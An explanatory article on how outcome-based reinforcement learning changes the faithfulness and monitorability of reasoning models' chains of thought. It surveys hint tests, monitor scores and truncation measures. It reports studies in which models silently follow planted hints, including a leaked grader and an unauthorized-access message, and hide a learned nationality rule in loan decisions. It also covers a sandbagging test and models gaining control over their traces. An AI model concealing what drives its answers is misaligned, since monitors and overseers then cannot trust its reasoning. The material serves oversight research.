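# How outcome-based reinforcement learning changes the faithfulness and legibility of reasoning traces

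## What is a reasoning trace, and why use one as evidence of how a benchmark item was solved?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a large language model writes before it gives its final answer. Ordinary language models write such text when a prompt asks them to think step by step. Since 2024, developers have also trained models, now called reasoning models, to write long traces by default. Engineers read traces to debug a model or catch misbehavior. Researchers also read them to find out how a model solved an item on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. How reliable a trace is as evidence of this depends partly on how training shaped it.

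Jacqueline Leighton's chapter in *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (2017), a book on educational testing edited by Ercikan and Pellegrino, includes a school arithmetic item. A cupcake recipe needs 2½ cups of cocoa to serve 4 people, and Molly has to serve 60 children. The choices for how much cocoa she needs are 10, 15, 24 and 37.5 cups. Before giving the final answer, 37.5, a model might produce this trace: "60 children is 15 groups of 4. Each group needs 2½ cups. 15 × 2½ = 37.5. Check: 15 × 2 is 30, plus 15 halves is 7.5, fine." This trace is invented, and real ones are messier. In DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, a model partway through an algebra problem writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again from the original equation.

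### How outcome-based reinforcement learning shapes a trace

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a high reward. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on a final answer that a program can check, and nobody grades the reasoning. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, notes that researchers also call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero almost entirely this way. One round of training on the cupcake item would go as follows.

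1. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness so that the outputs differ. DeepSeek-AI drew 16 outputs per question.
2. A program compares each final answer with 37.5. For a coding problem it would run the code against test cases.
3. Each output with the right answer gets a reward of 1, and each of the others gets 0.
4. The training algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rewarded outputs.

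DeepSeek-AI's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, also pushes down the outputs that did worse than the rest of their group. It turns each reward r into an "advantage" A:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs end in the correct answer, 37.5. The mean reward is 0.25, so the four correct outputs get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other twelve get about −0.6. Training then maximizes each output's advantage (A) multiplied by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, averaged over the group. GRPO clips that ratio so that a single update cannot move the model too far, and it subtracts a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the update applies to every token in the output, regardless of what that token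 contributed. DeepSeek-AI repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If one of the four correct outputs contains the line "15 × 2½ = 35, so the closest option is 37.5", it still gets +1.7 like the others, and the false equation becomes slightly more likely along with the rest of the output. Over thousands of questions, training does weed out bad arithmetic, but only because it mostly leads to wrong answers. A sentence that appears equally often in right and wrong outputs gets updates that roughly cancel, whether it is an honest remark about where the answer came from or padding. Nothing in the procedure directly rewards honesty or clarity.

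DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward had one other component, for putting the reasoning between opening and closing markers, regardless of its content. Once all 16 outputs comply, this component adds the same amount to each and drops out of A. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is a less clean case because DeepSeek-AI first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, partly because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read. The company then added a reward for staying in one language and had a safety model score the reasoning together with the answer.

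Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the trace may usefully reveal things that developers train the final answers not to show, such as an intention to cheat. Training shapes the trace only through its contribution to the answer, much as it shapes the network's internal activations, so the trace is under little pressure to look good. They add that this pressure is rarely zero, because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so training the answers to please people can also affect the trace.

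They also argue from the design of the network. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, information flows from earlier layers to later ones and cannot flow back within a single pass. A long enough calculation therefore has to be written out as tokens and read back in as input, so on sufficiently hard problems the trace must contain some of the working. The argument doesn't apply to easy problems, where a model may write out its reasoning out of habit rather than need, and it doesn't guarantee that people can understand the trace. It also doesn't show how training affects traces in practice. Measured faithfulness, for example, rises early in outcome-based reinforcement learning and then levels off.

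### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

Faithfulness is how closely a trace matches the process that produced the answer. Legibility is how well a reader can follow the trace, whether or not it is faithful. Monitorability is how accurately a reader can infer facts about the model's behavior from the trace, such as whether the model used a hint.

A trace can be readable but unfaithful. Suppose the model answers 24 to the cupcake item, but chooses 37.5 when the line "my teacher thinks it's 37.5" is added. If the trace then sets out 15 × 2½ = 37.5 and never mentions the teacher, a reader can check every step and still be wrong about why the model chose that option.

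In the reverse case, a trace might be "60 4 fif / half-two fif over, 37h". Suppose experiments show that each fragment stands for a step the network really used, and that deleting "fif" changes the answer. The trace is then faithful, but almost nobody could follow it. A reader would have to intervene on the text or the network to find out that it is faithful.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, describe a similar pair of cases. Detailed, checkable reasoning may have no causal link to the answer, and an answer may depend heavily on steps that are vague or incomplete. In both cases an outside reader cannot validate the solution. Causal dependence is only part of faithfulness, though. In the example with the teacher, the model might well need its written multiplication to reach 37.5 and still have chosen that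 calculation because of the hint.

Nobody can directly observe the computation that produced an answer, so researchers mostly test faithfulness through behavior. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a prediction task in which a second model sees the first model's answer and trace on one question, then predicts the first model's answer to a slightly altered version. If the cupcake question had 80 children instead of 60, a reader of the trace would predict 50 cups. That prediction would probably be wrong if the model had matched the original question to a memorized answer.

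The same paper measures monitorability with g-mean², the monitor's true positive rate times its true negative rate. A monitor that catches 40 of 50 hint-driven answers and clears 45 of 50 others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer has a true positive rate of 1 but a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the others. Both use open-weight models, not frontier systems. In the first, models analyzed code for security holes. Removing one direction from a model's internal activations changed its verdict on 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions. This is suggestive but borderline evidence that the stated reasoning was related to the answer. Yet a jury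 of three OpenAI models, given the code, the trace, the answer and the reference solution, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Two human experts agreed moderately well on the same material, so the information was probably there and the jury missed it.

In their other case, by contrast, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed under an authority's hint, but a rule that used only the final answers did just as well. The monitor's success was therefore not evidence that the trace had contributed anything.

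Li and colleagues also distinguish the raw trace from the processed version that some providers release instead. A summary can omit the original's hedging and backtracking or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Anyone who judges a benchmark solution from a summary is judging a different text, produced separately and for a different purpose.

### Response-process evidence

Educational testers have faced the same inference problem with people for decades. Each wrong option on the cupcake item matches a recognizable mistake (4 × 2½ is 10, 60 ÷ 4 is 15, and 60 ÷ 2½ is 24), so a teacher can make a decent guess at how a student reached a wrong answer. The right answer is less informative, because the student may have worked out the proportion, guessed with one chance in four, seen the item before, or picked the only option with a decimal point. A model could reach the right answer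 in the same ways, and its training data may have contained the item many times. A shortcut is any way of reaching the right answer without using the skill the item is meant to measure.

Lauress Wise, in another chapter of the volume by Ercikan and Pellegrino, remembers a physics teacher who asked the class to work out gravity on a fictional planet by measuring a pendulum's length and period. A student who had memorized the value for Earth could have written it down without deriving anything. But the teacher had hidden a magnet under the steel pendulum, which made gravity look stronger than it is, so the memorized number was wrong. Most benchmark items have no such safeguard against memorized answers.

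The standard reference on test validity in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional bodies publish jointly. The current edition, from 2014, defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular reading of test scores for a particular use. Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, list the five sources of evidence that the *Standards* recognize: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing.

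Response-process evidence is evidence that test-takers reach their answers by the process the test is meant to measure. Under Standard 1.12 of the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, testers should provide such evidence, or a theoretical argument, whenever their interpretation of a score depends on claims about test-takers' mental processes. NAGB's *Evidence based on Response Processes*, a slide from the board that oversees a US national assessment, applies this to tests of higher-order thinking, where testers must show that people are reasoning and not just recalling something. The claim that a benchmark measures reasoning is also a claim about process. Users who only want to know how often a model gets such items right are relying on a weaker claim, which needs less evidence about process.

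The classic way to collect this evidence is the think-aloud protocol, which the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed. Participants say whatever passes through their minds while they work, and the instructions tell them not to interpret or analyze it, as *Thinking-aloud methodology applied to health questionnaire development and validation* explains. Leighton's chapter gives the working rules for studies of problem solving:

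- The task should be moderately difficult, because moderately difficult tasks typically call for deliberate steps that people can put into words.
- If the participant falls silent for more than about ten seconds, the interviewer says "keep talking" and practically nothing else.
- Before hearing any reports, the researcher writes down the expected solution path. For the cupcake item this means identifying the problem and the known quantities, making a plan, carrying it out and verifying the result.
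- At least two raters then score each report against that path.

The rule about difficulty fits Korbak and colleagues' point that only hard tasks force a model to write down its working. The rule about fixing the expected path in advance would also help people who read model traces, since readers can easily find a sensible solution in a long text after the fact.

Psychologists have disputed the method. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people asked about their own thinking mostly offer theories of why they responded as they did. Ericsson and Simon replied that accuracy depends on how the researcher elicits the report. They pointed to a card-sorting study in which participants had seemed unable to state the rule they were following. When other researchers clarified the instructions, the stated rule matched the behavior in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Reports given after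 a task are weaker evidence, because they tend to summarize how a person thinks the solution went. For example, someone could report "I set up an equation and solved for the unknown" without having done so.

A reasoning trace resembles a concurrent report in its timing, since the model writes it before the answer. But if the network has in effect settled on 37.5 before the first word of the trace, the trace is a retrospective account even though it comes before the answer. The conditions also differ, because Ericsson and Simon's instructions steer people away from explaining or justifying themselves, while outcome-based training favors whatever wording raises the rate of correct answers. In that respect a trace may be closer to the written steps on a "show your work" problem, where the writing is part of the solving. How polished a trace is does not help distinguish these cases. *Large Language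 Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared a model's imitations of students thinking aloud with what students really said next, and found the model's versions too coherent, wordy and confident.

Testing specialists rarely use evidence of how people reach their answers. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, cite a review in which only 1.8% of validity papers examined it, and their own search found 63 relevant studies. They also warn that people can solve some items in ways the designers never intended. Zumbo, Maddox and Care, in *Process and Product in Computer-Based Assessments*, quote the view that think-aloud transcripts and computer logs are "traces of processes" and not the processes themselves, and they hold that testers must validate such data just as they validate scores. For a language model, that means experimenting on the traces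 before using them to support a benchmark result, for example by planting a cue and checking whether the text changes when the answer does.

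## Does training on correct answers make traces more faithful?

In small open models, rewarding correct answers often makes traces more informative during the first few hundred steps of training. The gains then shrink, and with some training data they reverse. Most of the evidence for a gain comes from hint tests, in which researchers plant a cue in the question and check whether the trace mentions it. Studies that used other models or measures have mostly found either no gain or a loss.

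### The hint test and its score

In a typical hint test on the cupcake item, a researcher adds the line "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is 24", and a model that normally answers 37.5 switches to 24. If the trace doesn't mention the professor, it leaves out the main reason for the answer.

Hints in these tests usually point to a wrong answer. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, plants wrong answers in questions that the model gets right on its own, so a switch to the planted answer is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model guessing among four options will often pick the hinted one by chance.

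If a reader flags 30 of 50 traces where the hint changed the answer, and wrongly flags 5 of 50 traces where it didn't, g-mean² is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Real data are messier, because a model may sometimes give the hinted answer without any hint, and nobody can tell which individual answers the hint changed. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, get around this by sampling each problem several times. Say the model gives the hinted answer in 10% of samples without the hint and in 50% with it. The hint then accounts for 40 of those 50 points, or 80% of the hinted answers. If the monitor (the model that reads the traces) flags 60% of the traces that end in the hinted answer, its true positive rate counts as 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, with a cap at 1. The formula also uses two true negative rates, one for traces written without a hint and one for traces where the model saw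 the hint and answered something else. If these are 0.95 and 0.80, the problem's score is

g-mean² = 0.75 × √(0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.65

Xiong and colleagues skip problems where the hint had no effect and average the scores on the rest. They drew only four hinted samples per problem, so each score is coarse. If the model gives the hinted answer in two of four samples with the hint and in a quarter of samples without it, the hint accounts for half of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags only one of the two traces then gets a perfect true positive rate. Averaging over many problems partly offsets this coarseness. But if training makes a model less likely to follow hints, fewer problems can be scored, so scores from two points in training may be based on different problems.

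The multiple-choice questions used three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a snippet of code that looked like a leaked grading function and accepted only the wrong option, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, giving the "correct" answer, and leaving it to the model whether to use it. The monitor, another language model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct), was instructed to count a trace only if it explicitly mentioned the hint, including when the trace then tried to check or justify the hint. A high score therefore means that traces disclose the hint, but the steps that follow could still be invented.

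### Two small models over 800 steps

Two 2025 papers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, reported that monitorability often improves early in outcome-based reinforcement learning and then levels off or declines. To test how general that pattern is, Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Both could already write long traces after supervised fine-tuning, so the results concern what reinforcement learning adds to that skill.

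The reward depended on the correctness of the answer and, with a weight of 0.1, its format. Training used GRPO with 16 outputs per question and ran for 800 steps. The data came from four domains: 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 coding problems, 3,600 science problems and 5,000 instruction-following prompts, which set constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Some runs used a single domain, one used all four, and one used all except instruction following.

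The table gives the change in g-mean², averaged over the two models and over test questions in science, code and general knowledge. It leaves out the mathematics tests, so the row for mathematics training shows how traces changed on other subjects.

| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further change, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four domains | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
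| Instruction following only | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code only | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics only | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column is the highest score a run reached in its first 300 steps, minus the starting score. This favors a positive number, because the best of several measurements would tend to beat the starting score even if scores only varied at random. The late column measures the change from that high point, which makes a stall or a drop more likely. The averages have no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern this explains. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the curves for most individual tests also rise quickly and then plateau or decline slightly.

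The early gain was not universal either. When Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on science alone, its score fell slightly on science questions, much more on code, and sharply on a sandbagging test. In that test, the prompt gives the model a reason to hide what it knows (developers will delete it if it is too capable), and the monitor checks whether the trace mentions that reason.

Adding instruction-following data to the training mix raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.63 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.50 for the 1.5B model. Training on the other three domains for 600 steps and then on instruction following for 600 more worked at least as well, with peaks of 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the 1.5B model. But those runs lasted 1,200 steps instead of 800, which gave them more chances to reach a high peak.

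Xiong and colleagues suggest that instruction-following data help because they demand strict attention to constraints. Another possibility is that such data teach a model to address every detail in its prompt, including any hint. The effect on the score would be the same, but it might not extend to shortcuts outside the prompt, such as an answer memorized during pretraining.

### Capability, response length and difficulty

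Xiong and colleagues found that accuracy rose in most of their runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and changed sign between models and subjects. Benchmark scores are therefore not a reliable guide to which models have the most trustworthy traces. For the 1.5B model, the correlation was positive in mathematics and often negative elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, it was negative in mathematics and clearly positive in code. When trained only on instruction following, the 1.5B model had highly monitorable traces but became substantially worse at the tasks. Monitorability depended on whether a model had trained on instruction-following data, rather than on how well it followed instructions.

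Two further experiments used the 1.5B model and 400 steps of mathematics training. In one, Xiong and colleagues varied the maximum response length during training. The average score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. Most of the drop came from code (0.47 to 0.30) and mathematics (0.41 to 0.34), while general knowledge barely changed. Accuracy rose slightly with the longer limits. Every version was tested with the same limit of 8,192 tokens, so the difference comes from training. Xiong and colleagues suspect that longer limits encourage diffuse, repetitive reasoning that is harder to monitor.

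The other experiment varied the difficulty of the training problems. A problem counted as easy if 8 to 16 of 16 attempts had solved it and hard if only 1 to 8 had. The average score was 0.39 after training on easy problems, 0.36 after a mixture and 0.21 after hard ones. The gap was wider on mathematics tests, with 0.45 after easy problems and 0.06 after hard ones. The paper's explanation is that a small model rarely solves hard problems and so gets little reward to learn from. Under GRPO, if all 16 outputs are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the correctness reward teaches the model nothing from that question. The low score after hard problems may therefore reflect too little learning more than any harm from the problems themselves.

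Scores also fell with difficulty at test time. They dropped as the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark got larger, and they were lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on easier college science questions. Korbak and colleagues argue that models have to write down their working on hard problems, but a hint such as a professor's answer removes the need for that work, however hard the question is. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model that can't derive the answer relies on the hint without saying so clearly.

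Arav Dhoot found that eleven models readily followed simple hints, but had to write out their work when using a hint required real computation. Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning therefore depends on the easiest route to the answer, and a leaked solution makes that route very easy. Leaked solutions help a model most on the hardest benchmark items, which may also be the ones where its trace is least likely to mention the leak.

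### Why might the score rise?

Xiong and colleagues looked inside the models for changes that went along with higher scores. One was entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Reinforcement learning typically lowers a model's entropy, because it concentrates probability on outputs that have already earned reward. A model that gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69 at that point, but if it gives one of them 0.99, the entropy is 0.06. In most cases, versions of the model with lower average entropy had higher monitorability. On a set of medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was about −0.82 for the 1.5B model. The proposed explanation is that the model settles into a narrower set of reasoning patterns, which happen to be easier to monitor.

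This is a correlation across stages of training, and many other things change during training. The difficulty experiment fits the explanation, since the entropy of the model that rarely earned a reward would have fallen less. But the study didn't test whether lowering a model's entropy by other means improves its traces.

The other change was in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens to produce the next one. Xiong and colleagues measured attention from the reasoning and the answer to the prompt, and from the answer to the reasoning. Scores rose with attention to the prompt from both the reasoning and the answer, but tended to fall as attention from the answer to the reasoning increased.

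If training made the answer follow more closely from the trace, we would expect the opposite. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights are only a rough guide to what information a model uses, but they see a risk of a "false sense of monitorability". Because the hint is in the prompt, a model that attends more to its prompt is more likely to mention the hint, which raises the faithfulness score whether or not the rest of the trace has anything to do with the answer.

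### Does the score measure faithfulness?

Xiong and colleagues also edited the reasoning instead of the question. They changed the conclusion of a draft solution and tested whether the final answer changed to match. For the cupcake problem, they would replace a closing "so she needs 37.5 cups" with "so she needs 24 cups" and see whether the model answers 24. They also checked whether the model gives the same answer immediately after the altered draft as it does after more explanation, which would mean the draft had already determined the answer.

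For Qwen3-4B, versions that scored well on the hint test also tended to follow the edited drafts on most tasks. For the 1.5B model, the two measures agreed on competition mathematics but varied much more on general questions. Xiong and colleagues take this as evidence that the hint test can stand in for faithfulness, though they want more work on its robustness. This evidence is limited because a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the initial drafts. The check therefore shows whether a model follows another model's competent solution, but not whether it depends on its own reasoning. Cutting the model's own trace short and checking whether its answer changes tests that more directly.

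Critics have also called the hint test too harsh. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it mistakes incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. A network's computation involves millions of numbers, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models that had not been trained as reasoning models. At least 80% of the traces behind hint-driven answers did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on those traces.

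- Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In those cases the trace had mattered to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.
- They sampled up to 128 outputs per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several hint-driven traces would mention the hint. For the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 traces, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or in the formatting of examples, more samples barely helped.
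- They put a trace that the model had written under the influence of a hint after the original question, without the hint. For the professor hint, this reliably raised the probability of the hinted answer.

In the last test, a model that sees the professor's 24 might write "60 ÷ 2½ = 24, so Molly needs 24 cups". If someone pastes that trace after the original cupcake question, without the professor's hint, and the model becomes more likely to answer 24, then the hint has worked partly through the trace, by changing the arithmetic. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such a trace is more than an explanation the model made up after the fact.

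A missing mention does not prove that a trace is disconnected from the answer. But that doesn't much help someone who wants to know how a model solved a benchmark item, because the model may still have chosen its calculation to fit the hint. Knowing that one trace in 16 would have mentioned the professor doesn't help much either if the reader has only one trace.

Their results also depend on a weak judge, a language model that labeled whether each trace mentioned the hint. Its labels matched their own annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of the tests on traces that contained no hint words, and the conclusions held.

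The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), overall faithfulness rates for the same traces differed by 12.9 percentage points depending on the classifier. The classifiers disagreed mostly about what counts as acknowledging a hint. For example, a model may write that a professor suggested B, analyze the question, and add that it also arrives at B. A keyword search counts this trace as faithful, but a stricter judge does not, because the trace presents the agreement with the professor as a coincidence. The gap was widest for hints that appeal to somebody's opinion. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested open reasoning models, a method built on keyword matching rated 97.3% of traces with such hints faithful, while a judge based on Claude Sonnet rated 53.9% faithful.

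A score of 0.6 in one study therefore can't be compared with 0.4 in another. Xiong and colleagues' comparisons between stages of the same run are more reliable because the monitor stays the same. Their results were also reasonably consistent with a second monitor, whose scores correlated with the first monitor's at 0.88 or higher on four tasks and at 0.62 on code.

### Other models and other measures

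OLMo-3 is an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, so outcome-based reinforcement learning can be compared with the earlier stages. Dhoot tested four of these copies, published after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), and outcome-based reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the better one.

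Dhoot chose 100 questions that the pretrained model could usually answer and planted a wrong answer as a hint in the metadata above each one. Each copy of the model answered every question 20 times. When the hint drove an answer, another model judged whether the trace hid the hint's influence.

The pretrained model followed the hint about one time in ten. It had the highest concealment rate, but mainly because its traces were incoherent, and many repeated the question for thousands of characters. Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the rate of following the hint and cut concealment to 43%, the lowest of any stage. In about half of the outputs that Dhoot describes from this stage, the model worked out the correct answer, pointed out that it didn't match the metadata, and gave the metadata's answer anyway. After DPO, concealment rose back above 50%. The traces no longer expressed doubt, and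 the model often changed constants or dropped a minus sign so that the calculation produced the planted answer.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning then made the model follow the hint less often, but when it did follow the hint, its trace concealed this about as often as before. This fits the plateau in the small-model results better than the early gain, though Dhoot measured only the end of the reinforcement learning stage and could have missed a rise and fall within it. The result also comes from one model family and one type of hint. A smaller, noisier test on GPQA pointed in the same direction.

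The clearest decline comes from models that answer questions about images. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial reasoning and counting, with a reward for the correct answer and a small one for format. Accuracy rose during training, but the share of responses whose trace was correct and agreed with the answer generally fell. Zhao and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, and note that it is narrower than reporting what produced the answer. Agreement is still close to a minimum requirement for such reporting, because a trace that concludes the car faces left can't be a full account of the answer "right".

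The reward does not discourage such mismatches, and on these tasks the models also barely needed their traces. When Zhao and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of five publicly available models trained in a similar way, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons, sometimes upward. In another test, they started the trace with a misleading statement. Several models still answered correctly even though their traces concluded the opposite, and the models least affected by misleading text had the most mismatches.

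Entropy over the answer options fell steadily in these runs, while agreement between trace and answer got worse. This suggests that sharpening a model's outputs won't reliably improve its traces, although Xiong and colleagues measured a different kind of entropy. Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets. Traces and answers agreed far more often in closed models from OpenAI and Google than in the open models, even with misleading text in the prompt.

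These experiments all plant a cue at test time. A benchmark reader may worry more about shortcuts that a model learned in training, since no line in the prompt reveals them. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study posted online, tested this kind of shortcut. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct short descriptions of loan applicants and asked it to judge who was likely to repay. But the reward followed a hidden rule that always counted approving Canadians and rejecting Americans as correct.

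The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. Its traces never gave nationality as a reason. They mentioned it in 43.9% of cases, compared with 42.8% before training, usually while summarizing the application. In one pair of applications differing only in nationality, the model treated a yearly shortfall of $1,090 as a minor concern for the Canadian and as a sign of financial strain for the American. Each trace, read alone, would look like a reasonable judgment.

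The researchers then froze traces that did not mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the prompt, and asked for the decision again. About 85% of decisions stayed the same, so the trace influenced the decision even though it hid the reason for it. A commenter on the post doubted that this dependence would last. In the commenter's view, the model decides from the nationality in the prompt, writes a justification, and then reads its decision off the justification because that is convenient. More training might teach it to ignore the justification. In a follow-up, one of the researchers let the model add to the frozen trace before deciding, and the share of unchanged decisions fell to 75%. When the researcher deleted the second half of the trace and had the model rewrite it, the share fell to about 37%.

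The study also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and income. The rate at which traces cited the deciding factor changed little. As expected from a reward for correct answers, it tended to rise if citing the factor had gone with correct answers before training and to fall if it had gone with wrong ones. If a model never cites nationality, the reward can't reinforce citing it. This model had also trained as a chat assistant and may have already learned to avoid citing nationality or gender. The rule was also too simple to require any written steps. A shortcut that takes several steps might well show up in the trace.

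The loan reward is an extreme case of a misspecified reward, which reinforces something other than what the task description asks for. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies such rewards as a cause of lost monitorability, separate from any pressure on the trace itself. Benchmarks and training sets with flawed answer keys or leaky tests could create the same problem by accident.

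The trend looks less favorable in frontier models than in the first 300 steps of a small model's training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's ability to control its own trace, which could make it easier for the model to leave a hint out. OpenAI calls this control an imperfect proxy for monitorability, and it doesn't measure whether models conceal more in practice. But OpenAI takes it, together with better problem solving without a trace, as a sign that traces will become harder to monitor as models scale.

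## After such training, does the answer depend on the trace?

In small open models, the answer often does not depend on the trace. After outcome-based reinforcement learning on many kinds of puzzle, cutting the trace short hardly changes the answer, and a reader could not work out the answer from the trace alone. The result varies a lot by task, depending on whether the task requires written steps and whether the model sometimes writes useful ones before training. Hint tests, such as those behind Xiong and colleagues' g-mean² scores, can't show whether the answer depends on the trace, because they only check whether the trace mentions a cue.

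### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues use two measures. Causal importance (CIR) is how much the model's answer changes when its trace is cut short. Once the model has written a trace of T tokens and an answer, they cut the trace after token k, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives its original answer. With the whole trace in place, this probability is p_T. Then

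CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer or anything else, so

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)], where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, JS runs from 0 (identical) to 1.

Suppose a model answers 37.5 to the cupcake question with a probability of 0.95 after its full trace, and we cut the trace at four points, the last of them at the very end. If the probability is 0.95 at all four points, CIR is 0, because the trace changed nothing. If the probabilities are 0.10, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95, the divergences from 0.95 are about 0.62, 0.62, 0.21 and 0, and

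CIR = (0.62 + 0.62 + 0.21 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.36

Natural logarithms would give 0.25 for the same probabilities, so scores are only comparable if they use the same base.

A model can score 0 because it settled on its answer in advance or because it is guessing throughout, as when it gives 37.5 a probability of 0.30 at every cut. Checking an answer also lowers the score. If the second model spends as long verifying its answer as it took to find it, there are four more cut points at 0.95 and CIR halves to 0.18, although the working that led to the answer is the same.

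Sufficiency (SR) is about the reader. Yu and colleagues delete any exact copy of the answer from the trace t, which leaves t′. A second model, the verifier v (GPT-4o mini), then follows t′ to an answer twice, once with the question q and once without it:

SR = 1 if v(q, t′) = v(t′), and 0 otherwise

The verifier can finish the calculation in "15 groups, each needs 2½ cups, 15 × 2½ =" without seeing the question, so SR is 1. It can't get an answer from "find the number of groups, then multiply by the amount per group" without the question, so SR is 0. The choice of verifier made little difference. When Yu and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1 mini, the changes in SR over training correlated at 0.97 with those measured with the original verifier.

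The measure is lenient, as they acknowledge, because a trace can skip necessary steps and still lead the verifier to a single answer. As written, the formula also compares the verifier's two answers only with each other, so a trace passes if it leads to the same wrong answer twice.

Neither measure covers honesty. The loan model's traces, for example, influenced its decisions and still hid the reason for them.

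### Forty puzzle tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model with about three billion parameters that had no earlier training of this kind. They used 40 of the 100-odd tasks in ReasoningGym, a library that generates puzzles and checks the answers with fixed rules. The tasks included small Sudoku grids, matrix rotation, letter counting and geometry, and the researchers favored those where the model's initial accuracy was neither very low nor nearly perfect. For each task they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, with eight outputs per question and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

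Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Those counts alone don't show that training does harm, since scores drifting at random would fall on about half the tasks. More telling, 18 tasks ended with causal importance below 0.1, meaning that the trace had little effect on the answer in nearly half of them. Tasks that started with low scores rarely recovered. The correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

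Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (0.57) but not significantly with gains in causal importance (0.17). A model can therefore become much better at a task, and its traces easier to follow, without its answers depending more on those traces.

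The traces show the difference. On geometry problems, the trained model computed slopes and line equations and found where the lines met. On a four-by-four Sudoku, it only restated the rules and wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers. On a logic puzzle called futoshiki, Llama-3.2-3B, another small model that Yu and colleagues trained, ended up with the trace "reasoning process here," a placeholder copied from its prompt.

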